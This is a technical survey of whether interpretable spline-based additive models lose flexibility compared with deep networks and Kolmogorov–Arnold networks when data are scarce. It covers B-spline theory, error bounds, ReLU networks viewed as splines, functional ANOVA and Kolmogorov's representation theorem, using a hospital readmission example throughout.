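# Do Interpretable-by-Design Models Give Up Flexibility? Spline-Based Models and Deep Networks When Data Are Scarce

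## What is being compared, and the claim in dispute

An interpretable-by-design model is a prediction model whose parts a person can understand directly, without a separate method to explain it afterwards. For tables of numbers, such models mostly add up curves of one variable, which anyone can plot. A deep neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, whose weights a person can't interpret individually. Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. The answer depends heavily on the number of training examples, and this report focuses on the low-data regime, roughly tens to a few thousand examples.

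### One task, two models

Suppose a hospital has records on 100 patients, with five measurements each (age, blood pressure and three laboratory values), and wants to predict who will be readmitted within 30 days. A statistician fits an additive model, which gives each measurement its own smooth curve and adds the heights of the five curves to get a patient's score. A doctor can see from the blood pressure plot that the curve is flat up to 140 and rises after that, and can work out any patient's score by hand from the five plots.

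A colleague fits a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard deep network, with two hidden layers of 16 units and 385 weights in total. The doctor can print all the weights and still not know how blood pressure affects the prediction, because the later weights act on mixtures of all five measurements. The doctor can also raise one patient's blood pressure in the input and see how the prediction changes, but the result holds only for that patient. For someone twenty years older, the prediction may change more, or in the opposite direction.

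Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that this difference is what makes additive models readable. If one input changes and the others stay fixed, the change in the output does not depend on the values of the others. Räz treats readability as a matter of degree and says it decreases with more inputs. He also distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. A doctor who reads the blood pressure curve correctly knows how the model uses blood pressure, but may still be misled about patients.

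### Splines and how to build them

The curves are usually splines, which are made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. With cubic pieces and distinct knots, neighbouring pieces have the same height, slope and curvature where they meet.

Software normally stores a spline as a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, the B-spline basis:

$$s(x)=\sum_i a_i\,B_{i,p}(x)$$

Here $p$ is the degree of the pieces and the weights $a_i$ are what the computer fits to the data. De Boor, in *B(asic)-Spline Basics*, defines the bumps by a recursion on the degree, now known as the Cox–de Boor formula. For knots $t_0<t_1<t_2<\dots$, the recursion starts from functions $B_{i,0}$ that equal 1 between one knot and the next and 0 elsewhere.

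To raise the degree, it uses the ramp $\rho_{i,p}(x)=(x-t_i)/(t_{i+p}-t_i)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between the knots $t_i$ and $t_{i+p}$:

$$B_{i,p}=\rho_{i,p}\,B_{i,p-1}+\big(1-\rho_{i+1,p}\big)\,B_{i+1,p-1}$$

The formula multiplies the left-hand bump by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 across it, and the right-hand bump by a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 across it. Adding the two products gives a bump that is one degree higher and one interval wider.

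One round of the recurrence turns functions that equal 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere into tent-shaped functions, and a second turns those into smooth humps made of parabolas. *Spline Basics* (2001) points out that this is odd, because both products in the second round have corners, yet the corners cancel in the sum. The lecture notes *B-Splines and Spline Approximation* credit the recurrence to Cox, de Boor and Mansfield, but trace it back to work by Popoviciu and Chakalov in the 1930s.

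Each bump is local, meaning it is nonzero over only a few neighboring intervals, so changing one coefficient changes only the nearby part of the curve. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives the example of a cubic spline on 50 intervals, which has 53 basis functions, only 4 of which are nonzero at any given input. The bumps are also never negative and sum to 1, so the height of the curve at any point is a weighted average of a few nearby coefficients. With evenly spaced knots, the height of a cubic spline at a knot is one sixth of one coefficient, two thirds of the next and one sixth of the one after. The list of coefficients therefore gives a rough sketch of the curve.

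The modeller still has to choose how much the curve may bend. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, illustrate this choice with a simpler smoother, which fits a straight line to the neighbourhood around each data point. If each neighbourhood contains only one point, the curve passes through every observation and reproduces the noise. If it contains all the data, the curve becomes one straight line and misses any real bend. They choose the width by cross-validation, leaving out each observation in turn, predicting it from the rest, and keeping the width with the smallest squared error. In splines, the number of knots or a penalty on bending controls this flexibility.

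### The model formulas

Hastie and Tibshirani's generalized additive model (GAM) is

$$g\big(E[y]\big)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, each $f_j$ is a shape function (the plotted curve for one input) and $g$ is a fixed link function. For yes/no outcomes the usual link is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a probability $q$. This is a small complication for the doctor with the ruler, since the curves add up in log-odds and not in probability. A curve that rises by 1 takes a patient from 10% to about 23%, but takes another from 50% to about 73%.

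An additive model has no way to express an interaction, an effect of two or more inputs together that no sum of single-input curves can reproduce. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, illustrate with $\log(x_1^2x_3)+x_2x_3$. The logarithm looks like an interaction but splits into $2\log x_1+\log x_3$, so only $x_2$ and $x_3$ truly interact. Their remedy adds selected pairs:

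$$g\big(E[y]\big)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A person can still inspect each pair term as a heatmap, although heatmaps are harder to read than curves. Three-way terms have no comparable picture.

A layer of an MLP takes the vector of numbers $h_l$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights $W_l$, adds learned offsets $b_l$ and applies the same fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry:

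$$h_{l+1}=\sigma(W_l\,h_l+b_l)$$

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed a network that puts the learning somewhere else. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) every connection carries its own learned curve $\phi$, and the nodes only add:

$$x_{l+1,j}=\sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

The name refers to a theorem that every continuous function of several variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition. In the implementation by Liu and colleagues, each curve is the sum of a spline and a fixed smooth function, each multiplied by a trainable scale. A KAN has more parameters than an MLP of the same depth and width, by a factor roughly equal to the number of spline intervals, but its inventors argue that it can usually be much narrower.

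KANs fall between the two groups. Every part of a KAN is a curve that one can plot. But the curves in the second layer act on sums from the first, so age's contribution to the final score depends on the other measurements, as it does in the MLP.

The model sizes below are for the hospital's five measurements, with cubic splines on five intervals per curve. The counts for the additive models exclude coefficients that only move a constant or a single-input effect from one term to another.

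| Model | Fitted numbers | What a person can plot |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 36 | 5 curves |
| Additive plus one pair | 85 | 5 curves, 1 heatmap |
| Additive plus all ten pairs | 526 | 5 curves, 10 heatmaps |
| KAN with two hidden nodes | 96, plus scales | 12 curves, two of them acting on sums |
| MLP with two layers of 16 | 385 | nothing directly |

Readable models are not necessarily small. Including every pair of inputs raises the additive model's parameter count from 36 to 526, which is more than the MLP has.

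### Three meanings of "flexible"

People who say that readable models give up flexibility may mean any of three things.

One kind of flexibility is what a class of models can represent if someone picks the best member by hand. Additive models approximate some functions badly, however many knots they have. If two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the best additive approximation to their product, in squared error, is zero everywhere. MLPs are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough MLP can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. KANs avoid the additive limit by composing curves. The conference version of *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a trained network computing a product from squares and sums, using $2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$.

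Another is learning, meaning how close the fitted model comes to the truth when trained on $n$ noisy examples. A class of models can contain an excellent function and still predict poorly, because data from 100 patients are not enough to find it.

The last is adaptation to structure that nobody specified. Liu and colleagues use the function $\exp\big(\tfrac1N\sum_i\sin^2 x_i\big)$ as an example. A single spline surface over all $N$ inputs becomes impractical as $N$ grows, while a network can learn that the inputs enter through a sum. A generalized additive model with a logarithmic link also represents this function exactly, since the logarithm undoes the exponential, but the analyst must choose that link beforehand.

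Automatic search can supply some of this adaptation. To find promising pairs of variables, Lou and colleagues split each variable in a pair at one cut point and average the additive model's prediction errors in each of the four resulting quadrants. They rank each pair by how much squared error these averages remove at the best choice of cuts. This makes it practical to search thousands of pairs, but the search finds only pairwise effects and cannot capture an effect that needs three variables at once.

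### Where the error comes from

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, turned the argument into one about constrained learning. They declined to define interpretability. They assumed only that someone can mark which models in a class $H$ are readable, without looking at the training data, and called the marked subset $H_I$. Write $R(\hat h)$ for the error of the fitted model $\hat h$ on new cases and $R^*(H)$ for the error of the best model in the class. Then

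$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^*(H)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^*(H)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error that remains even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the additional error from a finite, noisy sample. Moving from $H$ to $H_I$ can never reduce approximation error, because the best readable model was already in $H$. It may reduce estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise. Whether requiring readability lowers accuracy, leaves it unchanged or improves it depends on which change is larger.

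Whether adding a pair term improves predictions depends on the sample size. Suppose the hospital instead predicts a number, such as length of stay, by ordinary least squares. The average estimation error at the observed inputs is then the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by $n$. With 100 patients, this error is 0.36 times the noise variance for the plain additive model and 0.85 times after adding one pair term. The pair term therefore reduces overall error only if the interaction it captures has a mean square above 0.49 times the noise variance. With 10,000 patients, the threshold drops to 0.0049 times the noise variance. A moderate interaction, even if real, is therefore worth including for the large hospital but not for the small one. Penalties on bending would lower both thresholds, but the threshold would still fall as the number of patients grows.

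Lou and colleagues found that their models with pair terms performed nearly as well as the best unrestricted models on the data sets they tried, and sometimes better. They suggest that leaving out higher interactions reduced variance more than it added bias.

Both sides tend to overlook that a smaller model class is likely, but not guaranteed, to have lower estimation error. Only the upper bound on that error is certain to shrink with the class. Dziugaite and colleagues note a case where the bound misleads. If the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can fall in proportion to $1/n$, while that of a readable class that fits only moderately well falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The faster rate then matters more than the larger class's extra capacity.

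The subset assumption also doesn't hold for every comparison. Additive models are a subset of additive models with pairwise interactions, but not of MLPs of a fixed size, which can only approximate a cubic spline. So the rule that the restricted class has at least as high an approximation error does not strictly apply to the hospital's two models. On a smooth additive target, a small MLP may well be the model that cannot represent the right function.

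Requiring a readable model can also greatly increase the computing time needed for learning, even when it adds no approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues consider yes/no rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a short list of conditions joined by "and". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule and output it in that short form, though an efficient algorithm can learn the same function if it may output one very long list of conditions instead.

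### The dispute

Many of the people who built readable models believed that such models were less accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, opens with the statement that "often a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility", and gives neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees as examples of accurate models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, included a chart of the supposed trade-off in the call for proposals for its explainable AI programme.

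Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the necessary trade-off a myth and used the DARPA chart as the main example. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. It appears to compare methods on one fixed data set, although in practice analysts look at a fitted model, find faults in the data and try again. It is also unclear which methods a fair version would include. Rudin asks whether anyone would compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and draw a general conclusion about readability.

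Rudin's positive claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She says that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, after some preprocessing. In her example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while reading the models and repairing the data brought significant improvements. This is good evidence that readability can help a project, but it is less informative about a table of 100 patients that nobody can clean further or extend.

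Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, restate the position as "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff". They suggest a possible reason: many problems have a large set of almost equally accurate models, and a larger set is more likely to include a readable one. They also concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model must be extremely small. Their fitting method minimises the training loss plus a constant times a penalty for unreadability, and raising that constant can never lower the training loss. So they accept a trade-off on the training data but deny that it generally carries over to the final model. Their definition of an interpretable model also includes neural networks that reason from stored cases, so success with those networks is little evidence for the more specific claim that sums of splines suffice.

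The opposing argument is that a readability constraint removes functions from the class a model can learn. If the true relationship is one of those functions, the constrained model will miss it however much data it is trained on. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, make this point about additive models, which they say lose performance on data sets dominated by high-order interactions. But they grant that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets.

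That concession is consistent, because Rudin's claim is about the data sets analysts typically meet, while the objection is about the worst case. If the trade-off were truly necessary, it would appear on every problem, so a single data set on which the readable model ties refutes it. A guarantee that readability never reduces accuracy would also have to hold on every problem, and the product of two inputs is a counterexample. Liu and colleagues defend KANs as Rudin defends simple models, by appealing to typical cases, which they say physicists often care about more than worst cases. How far that defense holds depends on the data. Theorems about model classes can't establish whether age and blood pressure interact in the hospital's patients by more than about half the noise variance.

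## Approximation theory: how few coefficients a smooth function needs

Approximation theory can give the number of coefficients a curve needs because it assumes the target function is known exactly, without noise. How closely a spline with a given number of knots can match the target depends mostly on the target's smoothness $r$, the number of bounded derivatives it has. Smooth targets need very few coefficients, which is the best theoretical argument for building models out of splines.

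### The error law and where it stops

For a target $f$ on the unit interval and splines with $k$ evenly spaced knots, the classical bound is

$$\min_s\max_x|f(x)-s(x)|\;\le\;C\,k^{-r}\max_x|f^{(r)}(x)|\qquad (r\le m)$$

Here $m$ is the order of the spline, one more than the degree of its pieces, so a cubic spline has order 4. The constant $C$ does not depend on $f$ or $k$. Doubling the number of knots halves the bound if $r=1$ but divides it by 16 if $r=4$. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 100 times as many knots for $r=1$, 10 times as many for $r=2$, and just over 3 times as many for $r=4$.

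The exponent comes from Taylor's theorem. Between two knots a distance $h$ apart, a Taylor polynomial with $r$ coefficients misses $f$ by at most $h^r\max|f^{(r)}|/r!$, and $h$ is about $1/k$. Neighbouring Taylor polynomials don't meet at the knots, as the pieces of a spline must, but joining them costs only a constant factor. The proof uses a linear recipe $Q$ that turns any function into a spline. The value of $Qf$ at a point depends only on $f$ nearby, and $Q$ leaves polynomials of degree below $m$ unchanged. If $p$ is the local Taylor polynomial, then

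$$f-Qf=(f-p)-Q(f-p)$$

and both terms on the right are at most a constant times the Taylor error.

The law holds only up to $r=m$ because a cubic piece can't exactly match a fourth-degree polynomial. The function $x^4$ has infinitely many bounded derivatives, yet on an interval of length $h$ the best cubic has a maximum error of $h^4/128$. Halving the spacing divides that error by only 16. Moving the knots doesn't improve the rate, since the widest of $n$ intervals is at least $1/n$ long. Only pieces of higher degree give a faster rate.

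Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, checked the exponent on targets of known smoothness, built from sine waves whose amplitudes shrink at a chosen rate. With cubic splines, the root-mean-square error fell as $k^{-1.09}$, $k^{-1.96}$ and $k^{-2.88}$ for $r=1$, 2 and 3. They attribute the shortfall at $r=3$ to the limited number of knots.

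Splines can also approximate a continuous function that has no derivatives, but the error shrinks more slowly than for a smooth function as knots are added. De Boor proved in *On uniform approximation by splines* that for any continuous function $f$, the error is at most proportional to the largest change in $f$ over a distance of one knot spacing.

### A sine wave with 13 coefficients

For cubic splines the constant is known. Hall and Meyer (1976), in *Optimal Error Bounds for Cubic Spline Interpolation*, considered the spline that passes through $f$ at every knot and matches its slope at the two ends, and proved that

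$$|f(x)-s(x)|\le\frac{5}{384}\,h^4\max|f''''|$$

The fourth derivative of $\sin(2\pi x)$ reaches $(2\pi)^4\approx1558.5$. At spacing 1/10, the spline has 13 coefficients and an error bound of 0.0020. At spacing 1/20, it has 23 coefficients and a bound of 0.00013. The corresponding bound for a curve made of straight pieces is $\tfrac18h^2\max|f''|$, so that curve needs 50 intervals to guarantee the first accuracy and 198 for the second.

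Hall and Meyer split the error into two parts. A piecewise cubic that matched both the height and the slope of $f$ at every knot would differ from $f$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{384}h^4\max|f''''|$. The spline's slopes at the knots are off by at most $\tfrac1{24}h^3\max|f''''|$, which adds at most $\tfrac4{384}h^4\max|f''''|$ to the error. The total bound, $\tfrac5{384}h^4\max|f''''|$, can't be improved, because functions whose fourth derivative flips sign at every knot come arbitrarily close to it. The sine wave is far from that worst case, with largest errors of about 0.00045 and 0.000026.

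The theorem also covers slope and curvature, which matter to a doctor who wants to know where risk starts to rise. Each derivative lowers the power of $h$ in the error bound by one. At spacing 1/10, the sine's slope is wrong by at most 0.065, compared with slopes of up to 6.3. Its curvature may be wrong by as much as 5.8, compared with values of up to 39. The plotted height is therefore more reliable than the slope, and the slope is more reliable than the curvature.

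In practice, the target's slope at the ends is unknown. *Cubic spline functions revisited* (Jarre, 2025) points out that the error has no finite bound without an end condition, because any multiple of an oscillating spline that is zero at every knot can be added to the interpolant. A common choice is the natural spline, which sets the second derivative to zero at both ends. This works well for the sine, whose second derivative is zero there anyway. For $\cos(2\pi x)$ at spacing 1/10, it leaves an error of about 0.02 near the ends, ten times the Hall–Meyer bound. The extra error shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 with each interval inwards. Jarre shows that estimating the end curvatures from the four nearest values restores the fourth-power law, with a constant of 49/384 instead of 5/384.

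### What ten inputs do to the count

The direct extension to several inputs is a tensor-product grid, which has one coefficient for each way of choosing one bump from every axis. The table uses ten coefficients per axis and, like the hospital's table, leaves out redundant coefficients.

| Inputs | Full grid | Additive | Additive plus all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
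| 5 | 100,000 | 46 | 856 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 91 | 3,736 |

With cubic bumps, one patient's ten measurements involve $4^{10}$ of the grid's coefficients, about a million. Data from a hundred patients therefore provide information about at most roughly 1% of the ten billion coefficients.

With $k$ knots per axis, the error on the full grid still falls like $k^{-r}$. But the total number of coefficients $N$ grows like $k^d$ for $d$ inputs, so the error falls only like $N^{-r/d}$. With $r=4$, halving the error takes 19% more coefficients for one input and 5.7 times as many for ten. Approximation theorists have proved that no method, with or without a grid, can achieve a better exponent for all $r$-smooth functions of $d$ inputs if its $N$ coefficients depend continuously on the target. This includes networks whose weights meet that condition.

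An additive model avoids the problem by assuming that the target is a sum of one-variable curves. The error bound then grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the exponent does not change. If each of ten curves is off by at most 0.001, the total is off by at most 0.01. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove the same $k^{-r}$ rate for targets composed of one-variable curves as in a KAN. They stress that the exponent is independent of dimension because of the structure they assume, not because of the architecture.

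### Targets that are rough in one place

Even for a single input, the roughest point of the target determines $r$. Suppose an analyst uses constants on $n$ equal intervals to fit a step function, which equals 0 up to a threshold and 1 beyond it. If the threshold falls midway between two neighboring knots, the fit is off by 1/2 across that interval, so the root-mean-square error is $1/(2\sqrt n)$. That is 0.16 with 10 intervals, 0.05 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000, while the largest error stays at 1/2. A single knot placed at the threshold removes the error with only two coefficients.

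Smoother splines need more than one knot at such a point. A cubic spline needs three to form a kink and four to form a jump. Liu, Chatzi and Lai tried a target with a kink in the middle of the interval and measured an exponent of 1.46, although they might have expected 2 from its formula. With an odd number of knots, one knot fell exactly on the kink, and the error was about half that for neighbouring even numbers. It did not vanish, because one knot was too few to form the kink.

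The square root, whose slope is infinite at zero, shows how much well-placed knots can reduce error. A curve of 100 straight pieces that meets $\sqrt x$ at evenly spaced knots misses it by up to 0.025. Placing the knots at $(i/100)^4$ crowds them towards zero and cuts the largest error to below 0.00005. Evenly spaced knots would need 25 million pieces to do as well.

Those positions follow a rule from de Boor's *Good approximation by splines with variable knots* (1973). For splines of order $m$, the rule chooses knots so that the integral of $|f^{(m)}|^{1/m}$ is the same over every interval. The error bound then contains this integral, raised to the power $m$, instead of the maximum of $|f^{(m)}|$, which appears in the fixed-knot bound and is infinite for the square root. With $N$ knots, the error falls like $N^{-m}$ even for powers such as $\sqrt x$, a result that de Boor credits to Rice.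 He also reports a test on a differential equation whose solution changes very sharply near both ends. Russell and Shampine had reached an error of 0.0005 with 47 knots placed by judgement. Dodson's program, which moved the knots according to the rule, needed 19 for the same accuracy and reached 0.000002 with 47.

DeVore (1998), in *Nonlinear approximation*, distinguishes linear from nonlinear approximation. With knots fixed in advance, the sum of two splines is a spline on the same knots, so the fit is a linear problem. If each target may have its own knots, the sum of two splines can need the knots of both, and the problem becomes nonlinear. Free knots allow a fine mesh where the target is rough and a coarse one elsewhere. This extends the fast rate to functions that are rough in a few places, but it doesn't improve the exponent for a uniformly smooth function such as the sine.

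The best knots are hard to find. De Boor calls the search a "somewhat nasty nonlinear problem", because step-by-step improvement can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural network has the same difficulty.

### A ReLU network is a spline with learned knots

Many modern networks use the ReLU as their fixed nonlinear function. It outputs 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. A network with one input and one hidden layer of $K$ such units computes

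$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{K}v_i\max(0,\,w_ix+b_i)$$

Each unit contributes a line that bends once, at $x=-b_i/w_i$, so the sum is a linear spline with at most $K$ knots. For example, the single unit $\max(0,x-140)$ gives a blood pressure curve that is flat up to 140 and then rises. Training determines where the knots go, and some may coincide or leave the interval of interest (*Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks*, 2024). In experiments reported in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), training appeared to push some knots beyond the range of the data, where they no longer affected the fit to the training examples.

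In *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019), Daubechies and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of any fixed width of at least 4 can represent every linear spline with $n$ freely placed knots, if they are deep enough. For large $n$, they need at most a constant times $n$ parameters, so a deep network needs at most a constant factor more parameters than the spline.

Depth can also produce far more knots than there are parameters. The tent function $g(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the unit interval. A network with 20 hidden units and 61 weights and offsets can apply it ten times in succession, which gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, but the pieces all follow one pattern. Plonka, Riebe and Kolomoitsev (2022), in *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models*, showed that in networks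 with up to three hidden layers, the modeller can choose the positions of as many knots as there are independent parameters before the output layer.

The zigzags let deep networks escape the saturation that limits ordinary linear splines to an error of $k^{-2}$. Write $g_j$ for the tent function applied $j$ times. Then

$$x^2\approx x-\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{g_j(x)}{4^j}$$

with an error of at most 0.00000024 on the unit interval, and each further layer divides the error by four. From squares a network can build products and then polynomials of higher degree. *Deep ReLU networks and high-order finite element methods II* (2023) applies this kind of construction to free-knot splines of any fixed degree. The networks match the splines' rate up to a logarithmic factor in size, provided that their depth grows like the logarithm of the number of pieces.

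With several inputs, regions take the place of intervals. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) defines an affine spline as a division of the input space into regions, each with its own linear formula (plus a constant), and shows that deep networks built from ReLU and similar functions are compositions of such splines. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains the simplest case, a single ReLU unit, which takes the larger of two linear functions, one of them zero, and so divides its inputs into two regions. Later layers subdivide the regions of earlier ones. These regions and their formulas describe the network exactly. Networks with older activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are less closely tied to splines. *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions* (Huang, 2025) shows that two-layer networks of this kind can approximate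 smooth splines as closely as desired.

### Why training favours a few sharp bends

A second group of theorems explains which spline training tends to produce. Weight decay, a common penalty, adds up the squares of a network's weights. In the one-input formula, doubling $w_i$ and $b_i$ while halving $v_i$ leaves the function unchanged. If the penalty leaves out the offsets $b_i$, its smallest value for a given function is proportional to the sum of all $|v_iw_i|$. Since $|v_iw_i|$ is the size of the slope change at knot $i$, weight decay penalises the function's total bending.

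Classical smoothing splines penalise the integral of the squared second derivative instead. Suppose a curve's slope must increase by 1, evenly over a width $u$. The network's penalty is 1 for every $u$, while the classical penalty is $1/u$, which grows without limit as the bend becomes sharper. The classical method therefore rounds off a real threshold, whereas weight decay does not penalise its sharpness and tends to produce few knots.

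In *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, Unser (2018) let every neuron's nonlinear function take any shape, subject to a penalty on total bending. The optimal functions can be linear splines, with the number and positions of their knots fitted to the data. In *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) proved a similar result, in which deep ReLU networks solve a data-fitting problem like those in spline theory, and called these networks "deep ridge splines".

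In the newest version, *Function-Space Optimality of Neural Architectures with Multivariate Nonlinearities*, Parhi and Unser (2025) allow neurons that respond to several combinations of inputs at once. The resulting models range from shallow ReLU networks to the radial functions of classical multivariate splines. There is always an optimal solution with no more neurons than data points, whatever the number of inputs. All these theorems describe the best solution of the training problem, which gradient descent may fail to find.

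### Partitions fixed in advance and partitions learned from data

If both kinds of model are splines, the number of pieces can't explain why one is readable. The hospital's additive model, with five intervals on each of five measurements, divides the input space into 3,125 boxes. The first layer of its MLP divides the same space with 16 flat boundaries into at most 6,885 regions, which the second layer then subdivides.

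In the spline model, each edge of a box lies at a fixed value of one measurement, and 25 pieces of curve determine the predictions in all 3,125 boxes. Each boundary in the MLP's first layer instead depends on a weighted sum of all five measurements, with weights learned in training. A doctor could read the linear formula for one of the MLP's regions, but the formula applies only within that region.

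*SplineCam* (2023) computes these regions exactly, in time proportional to the area examined. The number of regions rises with the width of the network. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, used it to draw the slice of input space through three training images of handwritten digits. During a late phase of training, boundaries that had crowded around the images moved away. They trace the movement to a few hidden values that become much larger than the rest. In a small language model, setting the four largest to zero raised the average number of boundaries near a data point from about 12 to 43, while zeroing four random ones changed almost nothing. Such drawings show where the boundaries are, but they don't give a doctor a curve showing how the prediction changes with blood pressure.

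Learned boundaries improve accuracy on some targets. Suppose risk rises only once the sum of two rescaled measurements exceeds 1, so the target is $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$. One ReLU unit represents it exactly. A heatmap that interpolates between the values on an 11-by-11 grid uses 121 numbers and has an error of up to 0.025 along the line $x_1+x_2=1$. Halving that error takes about four times as many numbers.

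Training can move a network's regions even when its knots are fixed. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose neurons apply learned linear splines, typically with 10 to 50 evenly spaced knots. When the weights are limited so that the output can't change too fast, these networks can represent functions that ReLU networks under the same limits can't, including the absolute value. Their regions still depend on training because each knot sits at a fixed value of a learned mixture of inputs. The same is true of a KAN beyond its first layer.

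The main difference is therefore between a partition that the modeller fixes in advance, which a person can usually read, and one that the model learns from data, which adapts to the target. But a fixed grid over ten inputs is unreadable, and a curve with learned knots is as easy to plot as any other. *Adaptive free-knot splines*, by Miyata and Shen, develops such curves for noisy data, and they can follow even a jump. An additive model built from them could find a threshold at a blood pressure of 140 without the modeller specifying its location, but it would still miss a threshold in the sum of blood pressure and age.

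## Constructions that can fit any continuous function and still be plotted

A modeller can capture any interaction, including a threshold in the sum of blood pressure and age, with a model that can still be plotted. The model can either include terms that depend on several inputs at once or feed sums of curves into further curves, as a KAN does.

### Adding interactions order by order

The functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the analysis of variance, splits a function of $d$ inputs into a constant, single-input terms, pair terms and so on, up to one term in all $d$ inputs:

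$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{1\dots d}(x_1,\dots,x_d)$$

If the inputs are independent, $f_0$ is the average of $f$, and $f_i(x_i)$ is the average of $f$ with $x_i$ held fixed, minus $f_0$. A pair term is the average of $f$ with both inputs held fixed, minus $f_0$ and the two single-input terms. Terms with more inputs follow the same pattern. The variance of $f$ is then the sum of the variances of its terms. With correlated inputs, the split into terms is no longer unique.

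For two independent inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the product splits into

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)+\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)$$

The last term, the interaction, accounts for only one seventh of the variance, so an additive model captures the other six sevenths. When the inputs ranged from −1 to 1, the additive model captured none of the variance. How well an additive model does therefore depends on the range of the data as well as the formula. If blood pressure is spread evenly from 100 to 180 and age from 20 to 90, independently of each other, an additive model captures about 98% of the variance of their product.

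The additive model still cannot approximate every continuous function. For any sum of two curves, the values at the corners (0,0) and (1,1) of the unit square have the same sum as those at (0,1) and (1,0). For the product $x_1x_2$, these sums are 1 and 0. The additive model's errors at the four corners must account for this difference of 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more in size, however many knots the curves have. Adding a pair term removes the error for two inputs, but the same argument applied to the eight corners of a cube shows that a model with all pair terms misses $x_1x_2x_3$ by at least 1/8 somewhere.

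Including every order makes the model universal, because the last term can be any function of all the inputs. But with ten coefficients per axis, the complete decomposition needs exactly as many coefficients as the full grid, which is ten billion for ten inputs. It also has 1,023 terms besides the constant. In practice, modellers plot only the ten one-input terms, as curves, and the 45 two-input terms, as heatmaps. Each of the 120 three-input terms would need a separate heatmap for every value of the third input, for a total of 1,200 heatmaps even with only ten values.

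### Kolmogorov's theorem and the dispute over it

In 1957 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that curves and addition are enough to represent every continuous function exactly, if one may apply curves to sums of curves. For any continuous $f$ of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, there are continuous one-variable functions $\psi_{p,q}$ and $g_q$ such that

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d}g_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\psi_{p,q}(x_p)\Big)$$

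The hospital's five measurements would need 55 inner curves and 11 outer ones. The inner curves can be the same for every target, so only the outer curves need to depend on $f$. David Hilbert had conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables can't be built from functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and Kolmogorov went further by using functions of only one variable.

Nobody could read the 66 plots in the universal model that the theorem seems to provide. Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, proves a simpler version of the theorem that shows why. For example, interleaving the digits of two inputs, 0.37 and 0.52, gives 0.3572. This is a sum of one-variable functions, because the first input contributes 0.3070 and the second 0.0502. A single outer function can recover both inputs from the digits of the sum and return the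 value of $f$ at those inputs.

The outer function is very rough, however. The inputs 0.4999… and 0.9999… give a sum just below 0.5, while the inputs 0.5 and 0 give exactly 0.5. The two sums are almost equal, but the second input drops from nearly 1 to 0, so the outer function must jump even for the target $f=x_2$. Kolmogorov's own curves are continuous, which requires $2d+1$ outer functions, but they are still extremely jagged.

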